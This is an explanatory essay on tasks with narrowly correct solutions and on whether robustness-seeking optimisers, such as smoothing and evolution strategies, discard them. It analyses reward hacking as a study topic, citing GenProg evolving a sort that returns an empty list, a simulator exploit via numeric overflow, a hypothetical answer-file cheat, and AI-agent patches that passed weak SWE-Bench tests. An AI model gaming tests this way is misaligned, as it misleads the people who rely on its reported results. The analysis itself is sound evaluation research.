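# Tasks with narrow correct solutions and optimisers that prefer robust ones

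## What a narrow target is and why an optimiser might avoid it

A narrow target is a set of correct solutions so small, in some stated space, that most small changes to a correct solution make it incorrect. Valid proofs usually belong to such sets, as do exact programs, drug doses that lie between too little and too much, and the settings of finely tuned controllers. An optimiser is any procedure that searches for solutions with high scores, whether by training a neural network, breeding programs through mutation and selection, or trying out settings on a factory line. Some optimisers favour solutions whose neighbours also score well. Engineers and machine-learning researchers have good reasons for this preference, and some researchers now propose it as a guard against reward hacking, in which an optimiser finds solutions that score well without doing what the designer wanted. But the correct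 answer to a narrow problem also has neighbours that score badly, so such an optimiser may discard it along with the hacks.

### A sorting function and its near miss

A function that sorts a list is enough to show the problem. Fung (2021), in *Is this the simplest (and most surprising) sorting algorithm ever?*, gave one that puts numbers in increasing order. In the programming language Python it comes to four lines:

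```
for i in range(n):
    for j in range(n):
        if a[i] < a[j]:
            a[i], a[j] = a[j], a[i]
```

The function compares every position i with every position j, and swaps the two numbers whenever the one at i is smaller. Fung proves that this sorts the list in ascending order, though many programmers would take the `<` for a mistake because it seems to send the large numbers to the front. After the i-th pass of the outer loop, the first i numbers are in order and end with the largest number in the whole list, so the whole list is sorted after the last pass. Given 3, 1, 2, the function returns 1, 2, 3. With `>` in place of `<`, it returns 3, 2, 1. Ordinary exchange sort, which looks almost identical but starts j just after i, needs the `>`.

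The version with the wrong sign is a near miss, meaning a wrong solution that differs from a correct one by a small change. Practical algorithms have near misses too. *bsort* (2026) describes a method that sorts integers one binary digit at a time. The leading digit of a signed integer is 1 for negative numbers and 0 for all others, so a first pass in the same direction as the rest would put every negative number after the non-negative ones. The algorithm uses a single "not" to reverse the direction for that pass alone.

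An optimiser needs a numerical score for each candidate. For the sorting function, the score might be the fraction of test lists returned in increasing order. If every test list contains at least two different numbers, the `<` version scores 1 and the `>` version scores 0. The evaluator is whatever assigns the score. Here it is a test suite, but in other tasks it may be a proof checker, a simulator, a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer), a language-model judge or a person.

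The score landscape is a map on which every possible program is a point, programs that differ by a small edit are neighbours, and the height at each point is that program's score. An optimum is a point with no higher neighbour, and its width is how far one can move from it before the score drops substantially. A perturbation is a small, usually random edit, such as flipping a sign, changing a loop limit or adjusting a number slightly.

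A target can be called narrow only once we have specified which changes count as small. The function still sorts if `<` is replaced with `<=`, since swapping two equal numbers changes nothing. Exchanging the two `for` lines makes it sort backwards, as Fung points out, but reversing the comparison as well makes it correct again.

Smoothing replaces a solution's score with the average score of randomly perturbed copies of it. If the perturbation flips the comparison sign in one copy out of four, the smoothed score of the correct function is 0.75 and that of its near miss is 0.25. The correct function still scores higher, but by less. If the sign flips in half the copies, the two tie, and the smoothed score no longer shows which sign is right. For solutions made of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, the perturbations usually come from a bell curve whose standard deviation, σ,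 is called the noise scale. A robustness-seeking optimiser favours solutions whose neighbours also score well. It may smooth, as evolution strategies do when they score many random variants and move towards the better ones. It may instead penalise solutions around which the score changes steeply, or try to improve the score of the worst neighbour.

The designer of a sorting function wants it to sort every list, which is the intended goal. A test suite only approximates that goal, so its score is a proxy reward. For example, *bsort* with the "not" left out would get full marks on a suite without negative numbers. Reward hacking is optimisation that raises the proxy reward but fails the intended goal, and the solution it produces is an exploit. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how GenProg, a system that repairs programs by evolving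 them, worked on a buggy sorting program. The tests measured whether the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, since an empty list has nothing out of order.

Sign-flip noise has no effect on that exploit, because the program never reaches a comparison. With tests that check only the order of the output, the scores come out like this:

| Program | Does it sort? | Test score | Smoothed score, sign flipped in one copy of four |
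|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sign | Yes | 1 | 0.75 |
| Wrong sign | No | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always returns an empty list | No | 1 | 1 |

The correct function and the exploit get the same plain test score, but smoothing gives the exploit the higher score. Other perturbations, such as deleting the early return, would hurt the exploit more. The table therefore shows that the outcome depends on the perturbation, not that smoothing always favours exploits.

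### Where the preference for wide optima comes from

The preference is older than machine learning, and it began with products that factories could not make exactly alike. Davis (2021), in *The study of variability in engineering design*, traces one early statement of it to a 1957 paper by Jim Morrison, a glass engineer. Morrison's company sealed the wires of transistors with small glass beads. Too much glass spread across the metal disk and got in the way of the next production stage; too little left a gap in the seal. Morrison worked out how much of the variation in each dimension of a bead reached its volume. For a single dimension x and a result y the rule is approximately

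σ_y² ≈ (dy/dx)² σ_x²

so the damage depends on the slope as well as on the sloppiness. Where the curve is flat, the same error in x does less harm to y.

The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi later built a widely taught method on the search for such flat places. Box and Bisgaard (1987), in *The Scientific Context of Quality Improvement*, explain it with a pendulum. The time of a swing grows with the square root of the pendulum's length, so the curve flattens as the pendulum gets longer. A one-millimetre error in length changes the swing time by about two milliseconds on a 25-centimetre pendulum, but by only about one millisecond on a one-metre pendulum. Box and Bisgaard also mention cake mixes that turn out well even when the cook ignores the instructions, and the Ina Tile Company, whose kiln heated unevenly. Instead of buying a new kiln, the company put more lime in the clay, which made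 the tiles less sensitive to temperature.

Asilahijani, Steiner and MacKay (2009), in *Reducing Variation in an Existing Process with Robust Parameter Design*, put the same idea into a small model:

Y = b₀ + b₂x + (b₁ + b₃x)Z + R

Y is the property that matters, Z is a source of noise such as kiln temperature, x is a setting the engineer controls, such as lime content, and R is all the remaining variation. The engineer leaves Z alone and chooses x so that b₁ + b₃x is close to zero. Z still varies, but this has little effect on the product.

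All of this depends on real execution being noisy. Clausing (1998) attributes the noise to the environment, differences between manufactured units, and wear. A design that works only at its exact nominal values will usually fail. The engineers in these examples could also choose among several designs that worked, since more than one recipe makes a good tile, so they gave up little by preferring one that was less sensitive to noise.

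A second reason for seeking width came from neural networks. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994), in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, proposed an algorithm that looks for flat places in the error of a network, and developed the argument in *Flat Minima* (1997). Error is a score turned upside down, so the optimum is a valley floor instead of a peak. A flat minimum is a large connected region of weights in which the error stays roughly the same. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber draw a box around a set of weights, letting each weight w_i move by up to Δw_i before the network's outputs change noticeably. Up to a constant, the number of bits needed to write the weights down is

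−Σ log₂ Δw_i

A weight that tolerates an error of 0.1 takes about 6.6 fewer bits to specify than one that tolerates only 0.001, so weights at a flat minimum can be described more briefly. If a shorter description of the same data generalises better, flat minima should overfit less, losing less accuracy on new data.

An optimiser might avoid narrow solutions because a high score on limited data can be luck. Among many candidate programs, a few will pass ten particular test lists for reasons specific to those lists, and an optimiser that keeps the highest score will tend to keep them. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that a solution that works only when every number is exactly right is one of these lucky programs. But a correct sorting function is also narrow, because it needs its exact sign however many lists the suite contains. Testing on more lists would lower the lucky programs' scores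 but not the correct program's.

The third reason is recent and concerns exploits, which many people suppose to be isolated peaks. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that reward hacking in language models often corresponds to sharp optima of the proxy reward, and they propose penalising steepness during training. Some exploits fit this picture. In another case from Lehman and colleagues, an optimiser evolving software to brake landing aircraft found forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero. A somewhat smaller force would presumably have counted as enormous and scored terribly.

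Ackermann and colleagues assume, though, that the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers. If similar answers are those that share most of their characters, sorting functions violate this assumption about as badly as possible. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring similarity by meaning instead, which might place the two signs far apart. They also leave open whether their method prevents convergence to flat regions of wrong answers, of which the empty list is a small example.

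### The difficulty

Suppose a program that is meant to sort instead reads the test suite's expected outputs from a file. One wrong character in the file's name drops its score from 1 to 0. Fung's function also drops from 1 to 0 when one character changes. A rule that rejects isolated peaks uses only the scores of a candidate and its neighbours, which can be identical for these two programs. When they are, the rule must keep both or reject both, whatever the value of σ.

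Telling the correct program from the cheat requires evidence other than width. Testing both on new lists, with no file of answers to read, would expose the cheat at once. A proof of correctness like Fung's would identify the correct program, and ten minutes spent reading the code might too. Sharpness can still be useful evidence in a task where correct solutions are mostly wide and exploits are mostly narrow, but someone has to check that this is true of the particular task.

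Tasks also differ in why their correct solutions are narrow. A proof is narrow because its conclusion depends on every step it uses, so changing a sign in one line removes the support for everything that relies on that line. The theorem may have many other proofs, and rewording a sentence does no harm, but a yes-or-no checker gives a proof with one bad line the same score as gibberish. Programs are narrow because computers execute them literally. The engineer's reason for wanting width mostly doesn't apply to programs, because computers copy text exactly and code doesn't wear out. The input does vary in use, so a sorting function should be robust to different lists, but the person who runs it has no direct interest in whether it is robust to random edits of its own text.

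Too little of a drug does nothing and too much is poisonous. The noise in dosing is real, because these limits differ between patients and people mismeasure or forget doses. The score usually falls gradually towards each edge of the safe range, and aiming for the middle is sensible even if another dose would be slightly better for the average patient. Smoothing the score has roughly this effect. Controllers have a narrow range of good settings because of feedback. A heater control that reacts too weakly lets the temperature drift, while one that reacts too strongly overshoots, then overshoots again when it corrects. Several settings often have to match, so the region of good settings can be long in one direction and very thin in another, and a single figure for its width would be misleading. Parts also age, so the designer of a controller has a reason to leave a margin that the author of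 a proof does not have.

### The decisions, in order

Someone who has to choose an optimiser for such a task, or judge what it returns, faces roughly the following decisions.

1. Which changes count as small, and how many of them does a correct solution survive?
2. At the noise scale the optimiser will use, does a correct solution still come out ahead of its rivals? One can often calculate this before running anything. Noise in a model's weights needs its own calculation, because a small change in the weights may leave the answer exactly as it was.
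3. Are exploits in this task likely to be sharper than correct solutions? If not, a preference for flat optima is a poor guard against them.
4. Should the perturbations go to the solution or to the evaluator? Varying the test lists and varying the program's text are different experiments.
5. If the best solution stands next to a disastrous one, how much score is it worth giving up for distance?
6. If only a narrow solution will do, can the task be split into steps that someone can check separately, or can the evaluator give partial credit without creating new exploits?
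7. Is the solution that comes back correct, a near miss or an exploit? A high score with poor neighbours calls for an answer to this, and so does a high score with excellent ones.

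## How to measure the narrowness of a solution

A correct solution can be narrow because random guesses almost never find it or because small changes ruin it. The two usually go together, but not always. If any even number counts as correct, half of all guesses are right, but adding 1 to a correct answer always makes it wrong. Describing narrowness therefore takes two measures. The hit rate is the probability that a draw from a stated distribution is correct. The retention curve is the share of perturbed copies of one particular solution that remain correct, plotted against the size of the perturbation.

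### The hit rate

Hit rates can be extremely small, so it helps to express narrowness as −log₂ p bits, where p is the hit rate. Halving the hit rate adds one bit. If one draw in 1,024 hits the target, the target is 10 bits narrow.

Suppose a machine has five settings, and each must lie within ±1% of its range around the right value. Each window covers 2% of the range. If the draws are uniform and independent, then

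p = 0.02⁵ = 3.2 × 10⁻⁹

−log₂ p ≈ 28 bits

or about one draw in 312 million. A sixth setting with the same tolerance brings p down to 6.4 × 10⁻¹¹, or about 34 bits. At a thousand trials per second, the average wait for a hit goes from under four days to six months. But a sixth setting that works anywhere in half its range adds only one bit, and one that has no effect adds nothing, so the number of settings alone says little.

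Multiplying the windows is valid only if the settings don't compensate for each other. Take two settings that each run from 0 to 1, and suppose a pair is correct whenever its sum is within 0.01 of 1. With either setting held fixed, the window for the other is 2% of its range, and multiplying the two widths gives 0.04%. The true hit rate is about 2%, because the correct pairs form a long diagonal band.

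To estimate p, draw n candidates, check each one, and divide the number of hits k by n. For small p the relative error is about 1/√k, so an estimate good to 10% needs around 100 hits. For the five settings, that takes 31 billion draws.

Often no draw hits the target. The probability of n misses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n. A million draws without a hit therefore show, with 95% confidence, that p is below 3 × 10⁻⁶ and the target is at least 18 bits narrow. The task may still be solvable. A million draws on the five-setting machine would all miss 99.7% of the time, and a 95% chance of even one hit requires about 940 million draws.

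A run of misses is also weak evidence about how a better-informed search would do. If an engineer can narrow each of the five ranges to the right tenth, each window covers 20% of what is left, and p rises to one in 3,125, or under 12 bits. Similarly, the hit rate of random typing is a poor guide to how often a programmer or a language model will write a correct sorting function.

The evaluator's accuracy also matters more as p falls. Suppose a test suite passes one in every million wrong candidates. A billion draws on the five-setting machine would give about three correct solutions and a thousand wrong ones that pass. Counting every pass as correct would make the estimate of p about 300 times too high, so at least a sample of the passing candidates is worth checking with a stricter test.

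### The retention curve

For a solution x and random noise δ with standard deviation σ, the retention curve is

R(σ) = probability that x + δ is still correct

One can estimate R(σ) by making a few hundred noisy copies of the solution at each of several noise scales and calculating the fraction that are correct. With 400 copies at each scale, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points. If a correct solution scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0, R(σ) is also the smoothed score.

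If the five settings sit at the centres of their windows and each receives independent bell-curve noise, the curve is

R(σ) = [2Φ(1/σ) − 1]⁵

where σ is a percentage of the range and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. For six settings the exponent is 6.

| Noise scale σ (share of range) | Correct copies, five settings | Correct copies, six settings |
|---|---|---|
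| 0.25% | 99.97% | 99.96% |
| 0.5% | 79% | 76% |
| 1% | 15% | 10% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Doubling the noise from 0.5% to 1% does far more damage than adding a sixth setting. The damage also depends on where the settings sit within their windows. A solution with all five settings at the very edges of their windows is correct, but even tiny noise ruins 31 copies in 32. Its hit rate is the same as the centred solution's because both belong to the same target.

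A single curve can also obscure a direction in which the solution has almost no tolerance, such as one setting of a controller, so it is safer to draw a curve for each setting. For programs and proofs, the natural measure of a perturbation's size is the number of edits.

### Both measures depend on the coordinates

Suppose a drug's safe dose lies between 1 and 2 units. If we draw doses uniformly between 0.01 and 100, the hit rate is 1%, or 6.6 bits. If we draw the logarithm of the dose uniformly instead, so that every tenfold step is equally likely, the hit rate for the same drug is 7.5%, or 3.7 bits.

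Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, made this point about neural networks, in reply to the idea that flat minima generalise better. They studied networks built from rectifiers, units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying all the weights going into a layer of rectifiers by a positive number α, and dividing the weights coming out by α, leaves every output the same:

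(θ₁, θ₂) → (αθ₁, θ₂/α)

In the smallest such network, the output for a positive input x is w₁w₂x. The weights (1, 1) and (0.01, 100) give the same function, but adding 0.01 to w₁ raises the first network's output by 1% and doubles the second's.

Dinh and colleagues applied this rescaling to three common measures of flatness. If flatness means the volume of the surrounding region with nearly constant error, every minimum they considered has infinite volume, so the measure cannot rank them. If it means the largest curvature, rescaling can make almost any minimum as sharp as one likes without changing the function, because the curvature in θ₁ grows as 1/α². Rescaling can also make the worst error within a fixed distance of a minimum high, again without changing the function. They objected that flatness means little until someone specifies the coordinates, but did not dispute that the minima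 which generalise well in practice tend to be flatter.

The coordinates matter when choosing an optimiser. If training adds noise to w₁ and w₂ themselves, the network at (0.01, 100) will lose more accuracy than its twin. A retention curve in the optimiser's own coordinates is therefore the right way to predict which solutions it will keep. The curve is unsuitable for judging the function, because the optimiser may discard one network and keep another that computes exactly the same function.

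*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) offers a measure without this defect, and Rangamani and colleagues proposed a scale-invariant measure the same year. A measure can avoid depending on scale by perturbing each weight by a percentage of its own size. In the two-weight network, adding 1% to w₁ raises the output by 1% whatever the weights' values. Comparing outputs instead of weights is a more thorough remedy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, does not depend on how the network is parameterised, as *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) points out. However, *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) still lists the dependence on coordinates as a critical limitation of the flat-minimum hypothesis.

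Programs have the same problem, and Fung's four-line sorting function shows how large it can be. We can first treat the function as a string of characters. Renaming the variable `i` to `k` then takes four single-character changes. Making only one of them breaks the program, but making all four leaves its behaviour unchanged.

The same program can also be represented as a syntax tree, which records how statements and expressions nest inside one another. A single edit to the tree can copy the whole outer loop, which is harmless because the program then just sorts the list twice. Making the same change to the string requires inserting dozens of characters, and nearly every partial insertion would fail.

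Finally, we can treat two programs as the same point if they behave identically on every input. Renaming and repetition then make no difference, while programs that differ only in using `<` or `>` are far apart. Three different numbers have six possible orders, and a function that rearranges them may send each order to any of the six. That gives 6⁶ = 46,656 possible behaviours. Only one is correct, so the narrowness is log₂ 46,656 ≈ 15.5 bits, even though infinitely many program texts produce that behaviour.

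### Is code really narrow?

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra warned that changing a single bit of a program can have drastic consequences. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) tested how often this happens. They made random edits to 22 programs, including 14 pieces of production software and four small sorting programs. Each edit copied, deleted or swapped statements or machine-level instructions. They edited only code that the tests ran, made at least 200 variants per type of edit, and counted variants that compiled to identical code as one.

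After one edit, an average of 36.8% of a program's edited versions still passed all its tests, and the lowest share for any program was 21.2%. The average is the first point on a retention curve.

Weak tests may have inflated the share of variants that passed. When Schulte and colleagues tested a bubble sort only for whether it ran without crashing, 84.8% of its variants passed. For the production programs, whose tests ran well under half their code on average, 43.7% of variants passed. Even for the sorting programs, whose tests ran every statement and instruction, 26.7% passed, and this is the more credible figure for correct code.

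Schulte and colleagues also inspected 35 surviving variants of bubble sort by hand and judged every one to be a valid sorting program. Many changed an internal variable that no longer mattered or did some work twice. Twelve of the 35 printed different whitespace, which the specification allowed, but an evaluator that compared the output character by character would have rejected them.

Harrand, Allier and colleagues (2019) ran a larger experiment in Java, reported in *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants*. They edited six widely used libraries to produce 180,207 variants, of which 98,225 compiled and 23,445 passed the tests. They report that 23.9% of the compiling variants passed. Schulte's formula divides by all variants, including those that fail to compile, which gives 13%. The number of tests that ran a given statement explained almost none of the variation in survival, but many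 tests can miss the same fault. In one variant, the edit removed nearly everything a function did, and all 624 tests that ran it still passed. Harrand and colleagues regard the function as optional, though a user who needed it would call the variant broken.

Many wrong programs can pass respectable tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that AI agents try to fix. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones. For one problem, 25 patches failed to convert a password to text, but passed because the original test only used passwords that were already text. Agents wrote these patches deliberately, so the rate may not apply to random edits. If it did, Schulte's 36.8% would fall to about 30%.

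Checking the survivors by hand can also lead to mistakes. Straubinger, Degenhart and Fraser (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants*, studied a game in which players make small changes to programs. Fewer than 10% of the changed programs behaved exactly like the original, and many developers had trouble telling which ones did. For changes made by software, *Mutation Analysis* (2022) cites estimates of 10% to 40%, later refined to 23%. These figures should all be lower than the share of correct variants, because a program can behave differently and still meet its specification.

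In *Correctness Attraction*, Danglot, Preux and colleagues (2016) dealt with weak tests by choosing ten Java programs whose output they could check completely. For a compression program, for instance, they checked that decompressing the result returned the original text. In each run they changed one value once, without editing the code, by either adding 1 to an integer or flipping a true-or-false value. They did this at every possible point in the execution for a fixed set of inputs, and the output was correct in 67.76% of the 2,917,701 runs.

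Programs varied widely around that average. After adding 1 to an integer, the share of correct runs ranged from 29% for a program that computes MD5 hashes to 94% for an image-processing program. Flipping a true-or-false value was much more harmful, and the compression program then gave correct output less than 1% of the time. In quicksort, adding 1 never broke the output at 19 of the 41 possible places and always broke it at three. One of the 19 harmless places is where quicksort picks the element it divides the list around, and the algorithm works with any element.

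Even when the output is checked completely, the measurement still depends on the inputs. Stopping one loop in the MD5 program early did no harm on strings of 100 characters but broke the result on a string of 10,000. Danglot and colleagues warn that their percentages may be too high for this reason. A value that is wrong once also disturbs a program less than a permanent edit does, so the 67.76% figure is weak evidence of how many typing errors a program can tolerate.

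Code is therefore less narrow than its reputation suggests, at least for one edit, but the share of variants that still work can fall quickly as edits accumulate. For an insertion sort in machine-level code, 26% of variants still worked after one edit. If each further edit were independent and equally likely to break the program, only about one copy in 700,000 would survive ten edits. Yet Schulte and colleagues also produced working versions 250 edits away from the original by testing after every edit and discarding the failures. Long paths of correct programs exist, but a random jump will usually miss them. An optimiser that checks each small step can follow such a path, while one that averages over large random changes mostly averages over broken programs.

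### Proofs with errors and theorems that are true anyway

One bad line invalidates a proof, but published proofs contain many errors that mathematicians can often repair. The largest recent test is the computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff and dozens of AI agents rewrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They found many errors, most of them minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and conditions that an author forgot to state. The Lean version also has 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, but the classification still holds.

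The most substantial of the 34 concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification depends. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Repairing the proof took more than correcting a misprint. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) describes an alternative argument that avoids the faulty one. The repair is therefore evidence that the theorem had another proof, but much weaker evidence that the published text was nearly right.

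Some repairs are smaller. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, includes a 2018 paper by Noam Zeilberger. Translating it revealed a faulty step in the proof of a lemma and an easy fix. The lemma was correct, and Zeilberger (2026) suspects the referees missed the mistake because they believed the statement and read the passage too quickly.

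These cases probably make proofs look more repairable than they are. Mathematicians had relied on the classification for decades, so its main results were probably true. New results have had less scrutiny. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and that a sign error has since led to the retraction of three that had no Lean code. Three out of 722 is a small share, but people had had only about a month to find errors.

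Checking a proof in Lean can also fail to measure how nearly correct the written version was, because an AI translator can replace a bad argument with a good one and Lean will accept the result. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. The theorem is still proved, but the check does not show how many errors the written proof contained. Measuring repairability would require a record of what the translator changed.

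Comparing two versions of a solution can show that its idea tolerates far more change than its text. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compares parts of Anthropic's computer-checked proof with the papers behind it. The Lean proof follows the broad classical strategy, but some intermediate results cover only the special curves that the proof needs, and others use different definitions. Asher found no mathematical error in either version. Changing one of these definitions alone would break every step that uses it, but someone who understands the strategy can change those steps to match.

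Hit rates can express the difference between a narrow text and a robust idea. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 finds the right strategy, and one in four attempts to write that strategy out gives a valid proof. If no other strategy works, the solution's narrowness is about 12 bits, ten for finding the idea and two for writing it down. A mathematician who has the idea can discard a bad draft and write another, which takes only the two bits. Random edits to the symbols of a finished proof don't use the idea, so an optimiser that smooths over such edits doesn't benefit from how easily a person could repair the damage.

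## How to calculate when smoothing loses a narrow optimum

A retention curve describes one solution, but an optimiser chooses between several. Whether smoothing discards a narrow solution depends on how much of its score it retains under the noise and how much its best competitor retains. For peaks with a simple shape, you can calculate this before running anything.

### A tall narrow peak against a low broad one

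Suppose the score around a solution falls off as a bell curve of height h and width w. At distance x from the top, in one dimension, it is

f(x) = h·exp(−x²/2w²)

To get the smoothed score at the top, we multiply f(δ) by the probability density of the noise δ and integrate:

∫ h·exp(−δ²/2w²) · exp(−δ²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dδ

The two exponentials combine into one bell curve with variance s² = w²σ²/(w² + σ²). The area under that curve is s√(2π), so the integral comes to hs/σ, or h·√(w²/(w² + σ²)). If the peak has the same width in each of d dimensions, the square root appears once for every dimension:

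smoothed height = h·(w²/(w² + σ²))^(d/2)

For example, a narrow peak could have h = 10 and w = 0.1, and a broad one h = 6 and w = 1, with the two far enough apart not to overlap.

| Noise scale σ | Narrow, 1 dimension | Broad, 1 dimension | Narrow, 10 dimensions | Broad, 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.8 | 6.0 | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| 0.05 | 8.9 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| 0.1 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 0.31 | 5.7 |
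| 0.2 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 0.003 | 4.9 |

Setting the two smoothed heights equal gives the noise scale σ* at which the broad peak (h₂, w₂) overtakes the narrow one (h₁, w₁):

σ*² = w₁²w₂²(1 − r) / (r·w₂² − w₁²), where r = (h₂/h₁)^(2/d)

For these peaks, σ* is about 0.135 in one dimension, 0.033 in ten and 0.010 in a hundred. If the denominator is zero or negative, the narrow peak stays higher at every noise scale.

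Dimension matters because the losses multiply. At σ = 0.05 each dimension leaves the narrow peak with 89% of its height, and ten of them leave it with 33%. When the rival is much broader and there are at least ten or so dimensions, a simpler rule is close enough:

σ* ≈ w₁·√(2 ln(h₁/h₂)/d)

The height enters this rule only through a logarithm, so raising the narrow solution's score is an inefficient way to preserve it. In ten dimensions, raising the score from 10 to 100 increases σ* from 0.033 to 0.088, while doubling the width and leaving the score at 10 increases σ* to 0.067.

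Smoothing lowers the peak mainly through the dimensions in which it is narrow. If the widths differ, each dimension contributes its own factor √(wᵢ²/(wᵢ² + σ²)), which is close to 1 when wᵢ is much larger than σ. A solution with a thousand parameters, ten of which need precise values, therefore loses about as much as one with only those ten.

Real scores are rarely bell-shaped. With a pass-or-fail score, the smoothed score is the full score times the retention curve, which is 15% for the five-setting machine at σ = 1%. A wrong setting that earns 20% partial credit over a wide area would then score higher than the correct one. Anyone who has an example of each kind of solution can skip the formulas and compare the average scores of noisy copies of each at the planned σ.

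### What evolution strategies optimise

Evolution strategies are the clearest example of an optimiser that smooths. The version that Tim Salimans and colleagues popularised in 2017 trains a neural network as follows.

1. Start with a list of weights θ.
2. Draw n random lists ε₁, …, εₙ, each entry from a standard bell curve, and make n candidates θ + σεᵢ.
3. Run every candidate on the task and record its score Fᵢ.
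4. Estimate the direction of improvement as g = (1/nσ)·Σ Fᵢεᵢ, so that perturbations with high scores count for more.
5. Move θ a small step along g, discard the candidates, and go back to step 2 with the same σ.

Evolution strategies climb the smoothed score, which is the average score of the cloud of candidates around θ. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, argue that the procedure's resemblance to the textbook method of finite differences is therefore misleading. That method climbs the score of θ itself, estimating the slope there by making tiny changes and measuring how the score responds.

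Lehman and colleagues compared the two methods on two-parameter landscapes. In the Narrowing Path, the score rises along a ridge that narrows towards the top. At σ = 0.12 the search stopped well short of the end, because too many candidates beyond that point fell off the sides. With less noise it got further, and finite differences followed the path to its end.

The Donut is a round hill whose summit has been replaced by a small hole where the score is zero. At σ = 0.16, the search put θ in the middle of the hole because the ring around it gave the cloud its best average score. At σ = 0.04, θ moved far enough for most of the cloud to miss the hole, and at σ = 0.002 the whole cloud sat along the hole's edge. Smoothing can therefore return a θ that itself scores zero, which is worse than a mediocre solution. It is safer to test θ without noise before using it.

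The noise helped on two other landscapes. The Gradient Gap has a band of zero score across the way up, with no slope to follow. With σ = 0.18, some candidates landed on the far side, and their scores moved the search across. A finite-difference search stopped at the edge. Adding momentum, which keeps a search moving in its recent direction, also got it over the gap, but carried it into the zero region even when there was nothing beyond, whereas the noisy search stayed where it was. Fleeting Peaks has a row of small local optima on the way to the best region. The search passed over them at σ = 0.16 and got stuck on the first one at σ = 0.002.

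Lehman and colleagues then tested a network of about 167,000 weights that controls a simulated walking humanoid. They trained ten networks with evolution strategies at σ = 0.02, ten with a genetic algorithm, and ten with TRPO, a method that follows the reward gradient without perturbing the weights. All reached a score of roughly 6,000. They then made 1,000 noisy copies of each network and divided the median copy's score by the original's. The networks from evolution strategies kept significantly more of their score than the others. The genetic algorithm's networks were more fragile even under the much smaller noise used in their training (σ = 0.00224).

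Since all three methods reached the same score, preferring robust solutions sacrificed little performance on this task, and broad solutions must have been available. These solutions can't have been equally sensitive in all directions, because a bell-shaped peak in 167,000 dimensions would need a width of about 7 in every direction, or 350 times the noise, to keep half its height at σ = 0.02. Most of the weights probably hardly mattered. Researchers now apply evolution strategies to language models too, where the need for exact answers makes it harder to tell whether smoothing will lose the best solution.

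### Shrinking the noise during the search

One remedy is to start with a large σ and reduce it. Whether this recovers a narrow peak depends on where the search is when the noise gets small.

Suppose the two one-dimensional peaks are 5 units apart and the search starts halfway between them with σ = 1. The smoothed heights are 1.0 for the narrow peak and 4.2 for the broad one, and the slope leads to the broad one. If σ is then reduced to 0.1 once the search has reached the broad peak, the narrow peak again has the higher smoothed score, 7.1 against 6.0. But it is 50 standard deviations away, so no candidate will ever land on it.

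If the narrow peak instead stands in the middle of the broad hill, the smoothed landscape has its summit in the same place at every σ. The search climbs the hill first, then finds the narrow peak as the noise shrinks. A controller may have a landscape like this if rough settings work fairly well and exact settings work much better. Shrinking the noise should also help on the Narrowing Path, because the ridge is continuous and a stalled search can resume. But Lehman and colleagues kept σ fixed within each run, so their experiments don't test this.

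The problem remains even if the optimiser can adjust σ, as it can in a related method, natural evolution strategies. At the top of any peak, reducing the noise raises the average score. An optimiser that adjusts σ to raise the average will therefore shrink σ on the broad peak and settle there, just as it would on the narrow one.

One can also restart the search many times with small noise. Suppose each parameter has a range of 10, and a search finds the narrow peak only if it starts within 0.3 of the right value in every dimension. In one dimension, 6% of random starts are close enough, but in ten dimensions the fraction is 6 × 10⁻¹³. A search with no smoothing would miss this peak too, so the noise is not the only cause.

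### Survival of the flattest

Biologists have a version of the two-peak calculation in which mutation supplies the noise. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, reduce it to two genotypes. Genotype 1 leaves w₁ offspring, of which a fraction μ₁ are mutants. Genotype 2 leaves fewer offspring, w₂, but loses a smaller fraction μ₂ to mutation. (Here w stands for fitness, not width.) What counts in the long run is how many unmutated offspring each one leaves, and the less fertile genotype displaces the other when

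w₂(1 − μ₂) > w₁(1 − μ₁)

The comparison works as it does for pass-or-fail targets, with fitness in place of the score and 1 − μ in place of the retention curve. In one of the paper's examples, w₁ = 3, w₂ = 2, and genotype 1 mutates twice as often as genotype 2. At μ₂ = 0.2, genotype 1 leaves 1.8 unmutated offspring and genotype 2 leaves 1.6. At μ₂ = 0.3, they leave 1.2 and 1.4. The order reverses at μ₂ = 0.25, the error threshold, beyond which selection can no longer maintain the fitter genotype.

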